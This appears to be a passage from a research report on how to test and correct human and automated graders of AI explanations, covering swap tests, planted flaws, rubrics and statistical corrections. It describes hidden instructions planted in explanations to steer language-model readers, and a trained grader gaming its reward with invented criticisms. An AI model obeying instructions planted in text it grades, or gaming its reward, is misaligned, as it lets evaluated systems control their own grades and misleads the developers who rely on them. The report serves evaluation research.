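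Here "miss" includes cases in which the reader noticed the flaw but forgave it, or dropped an objection because of the explanation. The calculation can't separate these cases. It also assumes that graders skip the same share of both sets. The table shows how the estimates change when an assumption is wrong.

| Situation | Unread share, swapped set | Flaws that readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 30% | 36% |
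| Readers overlook 10% of swaps | 22% | 42% |
| Only 80% of unread explanations pass | 37.5% | 40% |
| Graders skip 40% of the flawed set | 30% | 25% |

The investigator should also check which graders passed the swaps. If three graders passed all four of theirs and the other seven passed none, the total is still 12, but most of the graders are reading the explanations. The interval of 18% to 45% would then be too narrow for graders in general, because it treats the 40 results as independent.

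Skimming is harder to detect. A grader who reads only the first few lines will usually notice a swap. The estimate of u can therefore be zero even if the grader misses every flaw near the end, where the people in PreferRead skipped the most. To detect skimming, the investigator can plant flaws at different points and compare how often graders catch early and late ones, or swap only the second half of the explanation.

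An automated grader may fail a swapped explanation because its vocabulary doesn't match the question, without having used the reasoning. Surface changes alone can affect these graders. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found that character edits meant to preserve meaning reduced GPT-4o's performance as a judge by 9–10%. A low pass rate on swaps is therefore weak evidence that an automated grader is using the explanation, though a high pass rate is strong evidence that it is not.

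Harmless edits, such as paraphrases, are a useful control. If the grader lowers the grade for these too, it may be reacting to signs of editing rather than the flaw.

### What planted flaws have shown about automated graders

Doddapaneni and colleagues took long answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written to 500 prompts and made 1,884 flawed versions, covering 22 kinds of error, including wrong facts, faulty calculations and ignored instructions. They also made 516 versions with harmless edits. Even with the best models and prompts, the graders missed the errors in more than half of the cases on average. The graders did relatively better when they had a reference answer.

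Those graders are now obsolete, but stronger ones still have trouble. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues ran a similar study of tasks that involve images. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, at the highest reasoning setting available, on more than 4,000 altered outputs. Some outputs were text about an image, such as a description with a changed color or a chart reading with 12% in place of 15%. Others were images made from a written prompt. People reviewed each alteration, rejected the overly obvious ones and set aside those that deserved no penalty.

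The graders missed over half of the flaws in some conditions. They did worse on generated images than on text about images, and more reasoning did not consistently help. They were least reliable when they scored one output alone and most reliable when they chose between the original and the flawed version. Ordinary grading is much harder than that choice because the grader has no flawless version to compare with the explanation.

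These failure rates don't measure how often graders skip explanations, because neither study combined its planted flaws with a swap test, and a grader of images may read the whole description but misperceive the picture. The measure for single outputs is also crude, because Khan and colleagues counted a flaw as detected whenever the score changed. A chance change in either direction would count as detection. So would a small deduction for a serious error, which means the measure would miss some lenient grading.

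### Hidden instructions and content questions

Investigators can test more directly whether human graders have read the text. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 1,868 ratings from 467 people, who each rated how assertive four AI explanations sounded. In one explanation, they hid an instruction to ignore the question and choose 6. They also added a sentence telling any language model reading the text to choose 1, which could expose people who had handed the task to a chatbot.

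They also asked multiple-choice questions about an explanation's content right after the rating, without letting raters go back to the explanation. They excluded from the analysis anyone who failed the hidden instruction or scored below four out of five on the content questions.

This rule catches most people who read nothing, but it misses many who read most of the explanations. Suppose there are five content questions with four options each. Someone who guesses every answer has a 1.6% chance of getting at least four right. Someone who reads 70% of the explanations and guesses the rest has a 69% chance, even though they skip as much as the graders in the worked example.

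A hidden instruction shows only that the grader read as far as that sentence, so it should come near the end. A content question, such as which theorem the second step uses, should have an answer that the grader can't guess from the problem. Neither test shows that the grader checked the argument. But if a grader answers the content questions correctly and still passes an explanation with a planted flaw, it becomes much less likely that the grader skipped the explanation.

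The respondents were told to expect attention checks, which may have made them read more carefully than usual. That is fine if the aim is to collect good ratings, but it makes the checks a poor guide to how people read without a warning.

For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues hired people to label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Some items included a check, an instruction to choose a particular answer. There were about 10 checks per 100 items in a qualification test, 5 in a pilot and 3 in the main round. Of the eight people recruited, one got only two of three checks right in the qualification test and was excluded for falling below the 80% threshold. The six who stayed scored between 83% and 100% across all phases, and all got 100% in the main round.

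The eighth person passed the checks but hardly agreed with anyone else about whether comments were hostile (the average kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Hakimi and colleagues excluded this person as well. Reading the text was evidently not enough to produce the same judgments as the others. The comments were typically only about 14 words long, so there was much less to skip than in a proof.

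With only three checks, whether a grader passes depends heavily on luck. A grader who reads 90% of items has a 27% chance of failing at least one check and falling below the threshold, while one who reads only 70% has a 34% chance of passing all three. More checks would reduce both errors but take more of the graders' time. At the main round's rate of 3 swapped explanations per 100 items, a batch would need more than 1,300 items to include 40 of them.

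Failure rates can also differ between groups. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), workers had to pass three hidden checks. In one experiment 12 of 76 workers failed, and in the other none of 36 did. The share of graders who did not read the explanation in one group may therefore be wrong for another.

Hidden instructions in an explanation are a poor test of whether an automated grader read it. If the grader obeys them, the text has affected its output, but the grader has also let the model being evaluated control the grade. A well-designed grader should ignore such instructions, so ignoring them doesn't show whether the grader used the explanation.

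### Reading time, comments and the spread of grades

Records of ordinary grading, with no altered explanations, also provide evidence, most obviously through reading time. A person who grades an explanation in less time than anyone could read it has not read all of it. A long time is less informative, because the person may have been doing something else. Short times are more convincing when the person also fails attention checks, as in *Pander Score*.

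Comparing a grader's times across items is often more useful than a fixed cut-off. At 250 words a minute, an extra 300 words should take about 72 seconds to read. If a grader spends the same time on long and short explanations, they are probably skipping or skimming the long ones. Timing tests don't work for automated graders, which always process the whole prompt.

Written comments are most useful for separating soft marking from the other causes. When an explanation has a planted flaw, the investigator knows what the comment should mention. If the comment names the flaw but the grade barely changes, the grader has read the flawed part and marked it softly. Both studies of planted flaws found cases like this, as did RealMath-Eval with real student errors. If the comment doesn't mention the flaw, the grader may have skipped it or failed to recognize it.

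A comment that identifies the planted flaw is better evidence of reading than a high number of complaints, because graders also complain about flaws that don't exist. Kumar and colleagues warn that when a grader can't see the relevant evidence, automatically revising the work in response to its feedback can make the work worse.

The spread of grades is the weakest evidence of whether graders read an explanation, because good explanations also get uniformly high grades. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models judge one another's answers. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, which they considered unsurprising because the answers were good.

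Their human ratings show that a narrow spread can be misleading. When annotators rated conciseness, 95% of their ratings fell within the range given by more experienced annotators, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.12. As with the feedback on code, someone who gave every answer a high rating would have looked accurate by the first measure.

Deliberately bad items are more informative, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues used these too. Some paired an answer with the wrong prompt, which is effectively a swap test. Others reversed the word order in each sentence or deleted up to a third of the characters. In the final dataset, annotators rated more than 97% of the bad items correctly. If all of these items had been swaps, the unread share would be below about 3%. But scrambled text is obvious at a glance, and the annotators were a specially trained in-house team. The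 researchers had also removed people who repeatedly failed and had others redo their work. The result shows what trained and monitored annotators can achieve, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary graders skip text.

### False alarms and graders who recognize the checks

Some graders who look careless are just fast. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of stories, each pair about 1,000 words long. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. At 108 seconds, the fastest student would have had to read more than 550 words a minute to finish a pair, even without spending any time on the six judgments it required.

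The researchers kept this student's answers because the student was an English major and professional reader, worked at a steady pace, and changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 points when removed. The student's background is a fairly good reason, but the other two are weaker. People can skim at a steady pace, and removing a student who had chosen at random would have changed the overall preference rate by only about 0.9 points. A few swapped stories would have been a better test of whether this student was reading.

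A quick grade can also be right when the item is clear-cut. If the first line of a proof assumes what it is supposed to prove, a grader can fail it without reading further. A quick pass is more suspicious because an error could be anywhere in the text, so investigators should compare grading times separately for passes and fails.

A rule that excludes people for low agreement could also remove someone who reads carefully but judges hard cases differently. On the most contested topics in the TikTok study, pairs of annotators agreed only 56–69% of the time, compared with more than 90% on clear-cut ones.

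Conversely, graders may learn to recognize the checks. Instructions to choose a particular answer look much alike, so graders can scan for them without reading anything else. Scrambled text is even easier to recognize. The perfect scores in the main round of the TikTok study could mean that everyone was reading or that they had learned to spot the checks.

Swapped explanations and subtle flaws are harder for graders to recognize as tests, especially if the investigator changes them regularly and doesn't reveal which items were tests. Real errors found by experts are better still because they show no signs of editing, but the investigator has less control over how hard they are to notice.

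An automated grader doesn't normally remember earlier items, but training can have a similar effect. Training a grader on planted flaws may teach it to recognize edited text, and published test sets can end up in a model's training data. New flaws of a kind the grader hasn't seen would be a fairer test.

The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern, but several causes can operate at once, as in the worked example.

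| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Swapped explanations often pass | The grader skips explanations or thinks only the answer counts |
| Swaps fail, but flaws near the end pass more often than early ones | The grader stops reading partway |
| Swaps fail, but flaws pass wherever they are and comments don't name them | The grader can't check the argument |
| Comments name the flaw, but the grade barely falls | Soft marking |
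| Flawed explanations pass more often with their text than without it, or when they sound more confident | Persuasion |
| Harmless edits lower the grade as much as flaws do | The grader reacts to signs of editing |
| Swaps and flaws fail, harmless edits pass, and ordinary grades are high | The explanations may really be good |

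## Ways to make graders use the explanation

The right remedy depends on why the grades are too high. Graders who skip the explanation need a reason to read it, while graders who read it but can't check it need help checking. Few studies have measured how remedies affect the grades explanations get, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Getting people to read

The simplest remedy for skipping the explanation is to make graders wait a minimum time before they can submit a grade. This is weak by itself, because they can wait without reading. For example, the short timer in *Pander Score* didn't prevent skimming. A longer timer would also slow down a grader who rightly fails a proof after one line, so it makes sense to apply it only to passes.

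A timer doesn't help if the workload leaves graders too little time to read. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of AI answers. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from the same model. A rater with ten minutes per task, like the one in the Guardian's report, would barely have time for the harder comparisons. Employers could time a few careful graders and use the results to decide how much time to allow per task. Paying by the hour or by the length of the text would also remove most of the gain from skipping long explanations.

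Long sessions may also be a problem. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten computer-science students' judgments of charts drawn by AI-written code with experts' labels. The students agreed with the experts on 96% of the charts that were meant to copy an original, but on only 65% of the pairs that differed in visual style. Wu and colleagues suspect that fatigue made the students overlook small defects. However, the students could also answer that both charts in a pair were good or both bad, which made agreement less likely.

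Giving graders time and pay doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. For *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) paid three administrative assistants their institution's normal rates to grade essays, with roughly six minutes per essay. Three research assistants graded answers to biology questions, with about five minutes per answer. Both groups' grades differed from the experts', by 16% of the scale on essays and 19% on biology. The model GPT-4.1, using the same rubrics, was off by 13% and 12%.

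The grading form can also encourage graders to skip the explanation. If it asks for a reason only when the grade is low, a high grade is quicker to give, so it should ask for a reason for every grade. A good reason for a pass names the step the argument depends on and explains why that step holds, unlike "clear and correct", which would fit any explanation. The form also shouldn't propose a grade. On average, the Greek teachers removed only part of the error in a proposed grade. No group graded without a proposal, though, so some of the remaining error may have other causes.

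A second grader can regrade a sample of the work, but the sample has to be fairly large. Suppose two graders have the TPR of 0.95 and TNR of 0.80 from the earlier example, and 60% of the explanations are sound. If both read every explanation and their errors are independent, about 9% of the explanations will pass with the first grader and fail with the second. If the first grader skips 30% of them, this rises to 17%. An employer would need to regrade around 130 explanations to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

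Swapping explanations detects skipping with far fewer items than regrading does. A grader who skips 30% of explanations and passes them has a 97% chance of passing at least one of ten swaps. Regrading is still useful for finding lenient marking and missed errors, though disagreement doesn't prove that either grader was careless. Two of the researchers in Feng and colleagues' study gave conflicting verdicts on 15% of the easier pairs of answers they both judged and 33% of the harder ones.

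### Making people think, and making checking cheaper

Some interfaces use cognitive forcing, which interrupts people before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants chose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the advice. In another they had to click to see it, and in the third they had to wait for it.

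Together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, so the graders most inclined to skip the explanation may benefit least.

A grading form could apply the same idea by having graders judge the reasoning before they see the final answer or anyone else's grade. This is an extrapolation, since Buçinca and colleagues studied people taking advice rather than grading text.

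In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of checking it. In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

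In a simplified version of this argument, a grader checks an explanation if

p · L > c

where p is the chance that checking reveals a flaw, L is what the grader loses by passing a flawed explanation and c is the cost of checking. Suppose checking a proof takes ten minutes, which the grader values at $3, and p is 0.3. Checking is then worthwhile only if passing a flawed proof costs the grader more than $10. If numbered steps and exact references cut the time to two minutes, the threshold falls to $2. For many graders L is close to zero, so a clearer layout may not be enough unless someone also checks their work.

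Two later experiments are consistent with this account. In one, explanations helped people recover from wrong answers to law-school admission questions, which are largely self-contained. In the other, by Palod and colleagues, arguments for the answer gave no such help with harder science problems. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and neither varied the effort of checking on its own.

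### Getting automated graders to use the text

An automated grader's prompt should contain the whole explanation and the standard for judging it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested how three models graded Thai bar exam essays when parts of the prompt were removed. Agreement among the models was 0.77 with the full prompt (1 is perfect agreement), but fell to 0.57 without the grading regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. The human examiners, who had all the material, reached 0.36. Agreement does not establish accuracy, because models can make the same mistakes. Removing the regulation also raised GPT-5.4 Pro's average grade by 0.87 points.

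Developers can sometimes shorten the reference material. Kumar and colleagues found that about a tenth of a source text helped the grader almost as much as the full text. Shortening the explanation is riskier because the developer may cut the part that contains the flaw.

Hiding the final answer keeps the grader from passing an explanation just because its answer is right. The grading prompt in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. The developer removes the answer letter, and the grader works through the problem before deciding whether the student's reasoning is accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The reasoning may still reveal the answer in its last line, and a grader that can't solve the problem may reject sound reasoning. Asking the grader whether acting on the explanation would succeed can also work, as it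 did for two of the three graders in Arunkumar V's study.

Developers can also require the grader to quote the explanation before giving a grade. A program can then confirm that the quoted words are in the text. But a grader can quote a sentence without checking it, and a general statement that everything is correct is even weaker evidence of checking. All the models in ChartJudgeBench had to give a brief reason for their verdict. One, Seed1.6-VL, accepted a chart with six data points on a line instead of five and wrote that it had observed no defects.

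Feng and colleagues tested the effect of having graders give no reasons. Their graders compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. The graders normally wrote a detailed explanation before each verdict, but a second version of the prompt allowed only the verdict. Without explanations, most graders became less consistent, meaning that their verdicts changed more often when the order changed or their preferences contradicted one another more often.

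On the harder comparisons, Qwen3-30B's consistency was 52% worse without written reasoning, while some other models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were as consistent as before or more so. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the reasoning and the strongest ones may not. Their main results don't quite support this, because Qwen3-30B was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 when both wrote out their reasons.

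Consistency is also an imperfect measure of whether a grader uses the text. A grader that calls every pair a tie without reading either answer would be perfectly consistent. Among the 13 models tested, though, the less consistent ones also made more errors on other benchmarks.

ChartJudgeBench examines leniency more directly. Wu and colleagues tested MiMo-VL-SFT, a small model that can judge with or without long reasoning. In one task, the model judged whether a chart matched an original, and in the other, whether an edit followed an instruction without damaging the rest of the chart.

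| Task | Reasoning | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an original | On | 78.8% | 66.7% | 0.46 |
| Matching an original | Off | 3.9% | 99.4% | 0.03 |
| Editing | On | 96.3% | 34.7% | 0.31 |
| Editing | Off | 60.1% | 73.8% | 0.34 |

Without reasoning, the model graded more harshly on both tasks. On the first, it rejected almost everything and could hardly tell good charts from bad ones. On the second, it could tell good work from bad about as well with reasoning as without, so reasoning mostly made it more generous. Written reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make a grader stricter, and its effect can differ between tasks even for the same model.

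Reasoning may be more useful in training. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) trained a model on human ratings together with reconstructed reasoning for them, then trained the same model on the ratings alone. It concluded from the comparison that the reasoning was essential to the grader's performance.

### Examples and rubrics

When a grader reads the text but grades too leniently, graded examples can show it the expected standard. Wu and colleagues added four examples to the prompt for judging edited charts. The table shows the share of bad edits each model rejected.

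| Grader | Change in points | TNR, four examples | TNR, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +20.3 | 84.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | +12.9 | 82.5% | 69.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +4.3 | 32.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +3.5 | 58.1% | 54.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | −0.6 | 32.0% | 32.6% |

The examples helped most with the two graders that were already best at rejecting bad edits. LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model trained to judge, did not improve. But the comparison covers only the share of bad edits rejected (TNR). If Gemini still accepted 95.1% of the good edits, its discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.79, but a 20-point drop in that rate would have cancelled the gain. The examples may also have shifted the grader's general tendency to accept or reject, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B when Ahmad and colleagues changed the mix of verdicts in its examples.

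A rubric can help a grader that can't identify what to look for, but studies seem to disagree about how elaborate it should be. Dev and colleagues at RAND compared five ways of instructing a grader and recommend the simplest, a single prompt with the whole rubric. Of the other four, one has a model split the rubric into weighted parts (criteria decomposition), and another has the grader make a separate yes-or-no judgment for each required item. The last two rewrite the prompt automatically and on the whole did worse than the single prompt.

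The table shows the average distance from the experts' grades as a percentage of the scale. The split version is criteria decomposition for essays and harmful requests, and the list of items for biology.

| Task | Grader | Single rubric | Split version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Essays | GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| Responses to harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% |
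| Biology | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Biology | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Splitting the rubric into separate items made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 on essays but more than doubled its error on responses to harmful requests. It helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other small models on biology, perhaps because they struggle with many criteria at once. Dev and colleagues suspect that criteria decomposition did badly because they tuned its weights on artificial examples. They did not test any reasoning models.

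The report's main result is an error reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points. The baseline was a weaker model that also used a single rubric, so the reduction measures the benefit of a better grader rather than a simpler method.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion with olympiad proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs from 0 to 7, either in one step or through a longer procedure. In the longer procedure, it picked the known solution most similar to the proof, divided that solution into steps, distributed the 7 points among them and then graded the proof. One variant awarded points for milestones, intermediate results that the proof must establish. The table gives the average error in points on two sets of AI-written proofs.

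| What the grader had | Recent competitions | Olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Rubric based on that solution | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The one-step grader did worse than a grader that ignored the proofs and gave each one the average grade, which would have produced errors of about 1.87 and 1.68 points. Its grades still had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the experts', so it had used the proofs, but it gave weak ones too many points. The reference solution alone barely helped on the recent competitions, but the rubrics made a large difference on both sets. Averaging several gradings didn't consistently help most versions, so more computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

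The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's "single" rubric for biology already listed up to 22 expert criteria for a question. RAND's results are evidence against splitting the grading into separate judgments, while Mahdavi and colleagues' results support telling the grader exactly what to find. A milestone rubric also makes the grader look for particular statements in the proof, which is hard to do without using the text. But a rubric written by a model needs checking, because Ma and colleagues found that newly generated marking schemes made o3 less accurate.

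Even a rough rubric may help if it stays the same. When Feng and colleagues had graders write one rubric per question and use it for every comparison, changing the order led to conflicting verdicts 16% less often.

### Checking the grader's criticisms

A grader under pressure to find flaws may invent them or penalize trivial ones. In ChartJudgeBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B often objected to minor visual differences between charts that were acceptable overall. Invented faults also do harm when a model revises its work in response. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of revision on instruction-following tasks with a grader that lacked the necessary material, and the answers got worse with each round.

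A grader's harshness matters most when the work is good. Suppose 90% of a model's explanations are sound, and a stricter prompt raises the grader's TNR from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowers its TPR from 0.95 to 0.85. Discrimination stays at 0.75, but the pass rate drops from 87.5% to 77.5%, much further below the true 90%.

DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), which trains a model to write and grade proofs, addressed this by grading the grader's criticisms. Its grader lists the problems in a proof and then gives the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, training rewarded the grader for matching the expert's score, so it could be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof 0 while describing errors that weren't there.

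They therefore trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Its verdict became part of the grader's reward:

reward = format · score accuracy · quality of the criticisms

Because the terms are multiplied, the grader gets little reward for a correct score if its criticisms are false. The check raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Some of the rise may have come from the grader learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, since the meta-verifier helped to train it.

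A check of this kind can't detect a flaw that the grader never mentions. To find more flaws, the developers ran the grader several times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to discard unfounded objections. An invented example, in which the grader has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80, shows why this could work. Three independent readings catch nearly every flaw but also produce more false alarms. A check then removes 80% of the false objections and wrongly removes 10% of the true ones.

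| Procedure | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Three readings, any objection fails the proof | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Three readings, only confirmed objections count | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Real gains are likely to be smaller because repeated readings by one model aren't independent. A model that can't follow a step will probably miss the same flaw each time. When Wu and colleagues took a majority vote over up to nine judgments of each chart, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro improved on some tasks, but most open models improved little or got slightly worse.

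## Correcting grades that have already been given

Experts can't regrade everything, so developers often have to work with the grades they already have. If they know how often a grader passes sound explanations and how often it passes flawed ones, they can correct a model's pass rate without knowing why the grader makes mistakes. The correction fixes only the average, and it gets less precise as the grader skips more explanations. It can also make a comparison between two models worse.

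### The Rogan–Gladen correction

With x as the share of a model's explanations that are sound, the earlier formula for the pass rate simplifies to

pass rate = (1 − TNR) + x · J

and solving for x gives

x = (pass rate − (1 − TNR)) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Subtracting 1 − TNR removes the passes a model would get even if all its explanations were flawed. Dividing by J restores the differences that the grader's errors have shrunk.

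The invented grader who skips 30% of explanations has a TNR of 0.56, a J of 0.525 and a pass rate of 75.5%. The formula returns (0.755 − 0.44) / 0.525 = 0.60, the true share. It would return the same result for a grader who read everything but forgave some flaws, as long as the error rates were the same.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to automated graders. They show that an uncorrected pass rate is too high when x is below

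(1 − TNR) / ((1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR))

and too low when x is above it. This threshold is 80% for the invented grader who reads everything and 93% for the one who skips 30%. Skipping therefore inflates the pass rate of almost any model, though a model with 97% sound explanations would still come out slightly too low.

### The price in precision

Dividing by J also magnifies chance variation in the pass rate. With n graded explanations and known error rates, the standard error of the corrected rate (the typical size of the chance error) is

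√(p(1 − p) / n) / J

where p is the pass rate. In practice, developers have to estimate TPR and TNR from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance, which is the square of the standard error, as

(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + x² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁) / J²

for a calibration set with m₀ flawed explanations and m₁ sound ones. The table applies both formulas to a model with 200 graded explanations, 60% of them sound, and a calibration set of 80 flawed and 120 sound ones. Its figures are calculations for the invented grader, not results from a study.

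| Unread share | Pass rate | J | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.75 | 4.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 30% | 75.5% | 0.525 | 5.8 points | 7.4 points |
| 80% | 93% | 0.15 | 12.0 points | 16.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. If 80% of explanations go unread and the error rates are estimated, it would run from roughly 27% to 93%. A grader who reads none of the explanations passes 100% of them for any model, so no correction can recover the true rate from that grader's pass rate.

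### How many trusted grades it takes

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 calibration items can give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, in an example with a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.7 and an unlimited supply of graded items. This example is unusually favorable. Its pass rate is 30%, which is what a model with no sound explanations would get, so the estimate is close to zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

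The invented graders require more trusted grades. An interval 10 points wide takes about 250 for the grader who reads everything and about 660 for the one who skips 30%, even if the number of items they grade is unlimited. A developer with that many trusted grades might not need the grader at all. If the calibration set is a random sample of the model's own explanations, the share of sound ones in it is already an estimate of x, and about 370 trusted grades would give the same 10-point interval.

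A newer method, PPI++, combines both sources of information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives it as

x = share sound in the calibration set + λ · (pass rate on all items − pass rate in the calibration set)

where λ is the weight that makes the estimate most precise. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the trusted grades. The next table compares standard errors for the invented grader with 200 trusted grades and unlimited graded items.

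| Unread share | Trusted grades alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 points | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 30% | 3.5 points | 4.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 80% | 3.5 points | 11.5 points | 3.3 points |

PPI++ is more precise in every row, but it needs trusted grades for each new model. Developers can in principle use Rogan–Gladen on many models with a single calibration set.

The mix of valid and flawed items in the calibration set also affects the uncertainty of the corrected grade. In the code feedback study by Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A random sample of 200 comments from that study would include about 15 invalid ones, so a TNR estimate of 25% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten items of each kind, and then collecting more of whichever kind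 adds most to the uncertainty. For the invented grader who skips 30%, flawed explanations should make up about 64% of the calibration set. Planting flaws is an easy way to get more of them, but graders may notice planted flaws more or less often than the model's own, which would make the estimated TNR wrong.

### Comparing models with one set of error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of sound explanations differs between the calibration set and the items being corrected. Lee and colleagues count this as an advantage over other methods. The correction requires the grader's verdict to depend only on whether the explanation is sound, which isn't true of a grader who skips long explanations more often than short ones.

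Suppose 60% of a second model's explanations are also sound, but its explanations are longer and the invented grader skips 60% of them. Its pass rate is 86%. With the grader's error rates on this model (a TNR of 0.32 and a J of 0.30), the correction returns 60%. With the grader's error rates on the first model, it returns (0.86 − 0.44) / 0.525 = 80%. Using the first model's rates for both therefore makes two equally good models seem 20 points apart, nearly twice the 10.5-point gap between their uncorrected pass rates.

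*Bias and Uncertainty* found real cases of this problem when it compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the subject, the grader and the model that wrote the answers. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
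| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was the better model, but the uncorrected grades put it well behind Qwen, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made this false gap much larger. The 95% interval for that estimate excluded zero, so a developer would have been confident that Qwen was better. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false gap, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

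The paper therefore recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. This is sensible but can fail. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind when the models were nearly tied. The results also don't establish why the graders did worse on Gemma's answers, so they aren't evidence that graders skipped the explanations.

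### Adding more graders

Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of 14 automated graders by voting and compared the results with human labels for six models. With a simple majority vote, the largest error in any model's share of valid comments was 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired some of the missing and badly formatted verdicts. With a veto rule that rejected a comment whenever at least four graders did, the largest error was 2.8 points.

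The veto was accurate on average but poor at finding invalid comments, with a TPR of 95.5% and a TNR of only 30.9%. At these rates, wrongly rejected comments cancel out wrongly accepted ones when about 94% of comments are valid, which is close to the true share for most of the six models. If only 60% were valid, the same rates would give a pass rate of 85%. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

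Extra graders add little when they all make the same mistakes. In this study, 26% of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have rejected them. If each grader had independently rejected a quarter of the invalid comments, fewer than 2% would have been accepted by all 14.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly graders' errors are correlated. The graders chose the better of two answers, and a jury consisted of repeated votes by one model. On one benchmark, the correlation between errors was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always wrong together. Calculations that assumed independent errors missed the juries' accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on this benchmark and 9.3 on another. Accounting for the correlation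 reduced these gaps to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Juries that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, a similar calculation gives only 80.5%.

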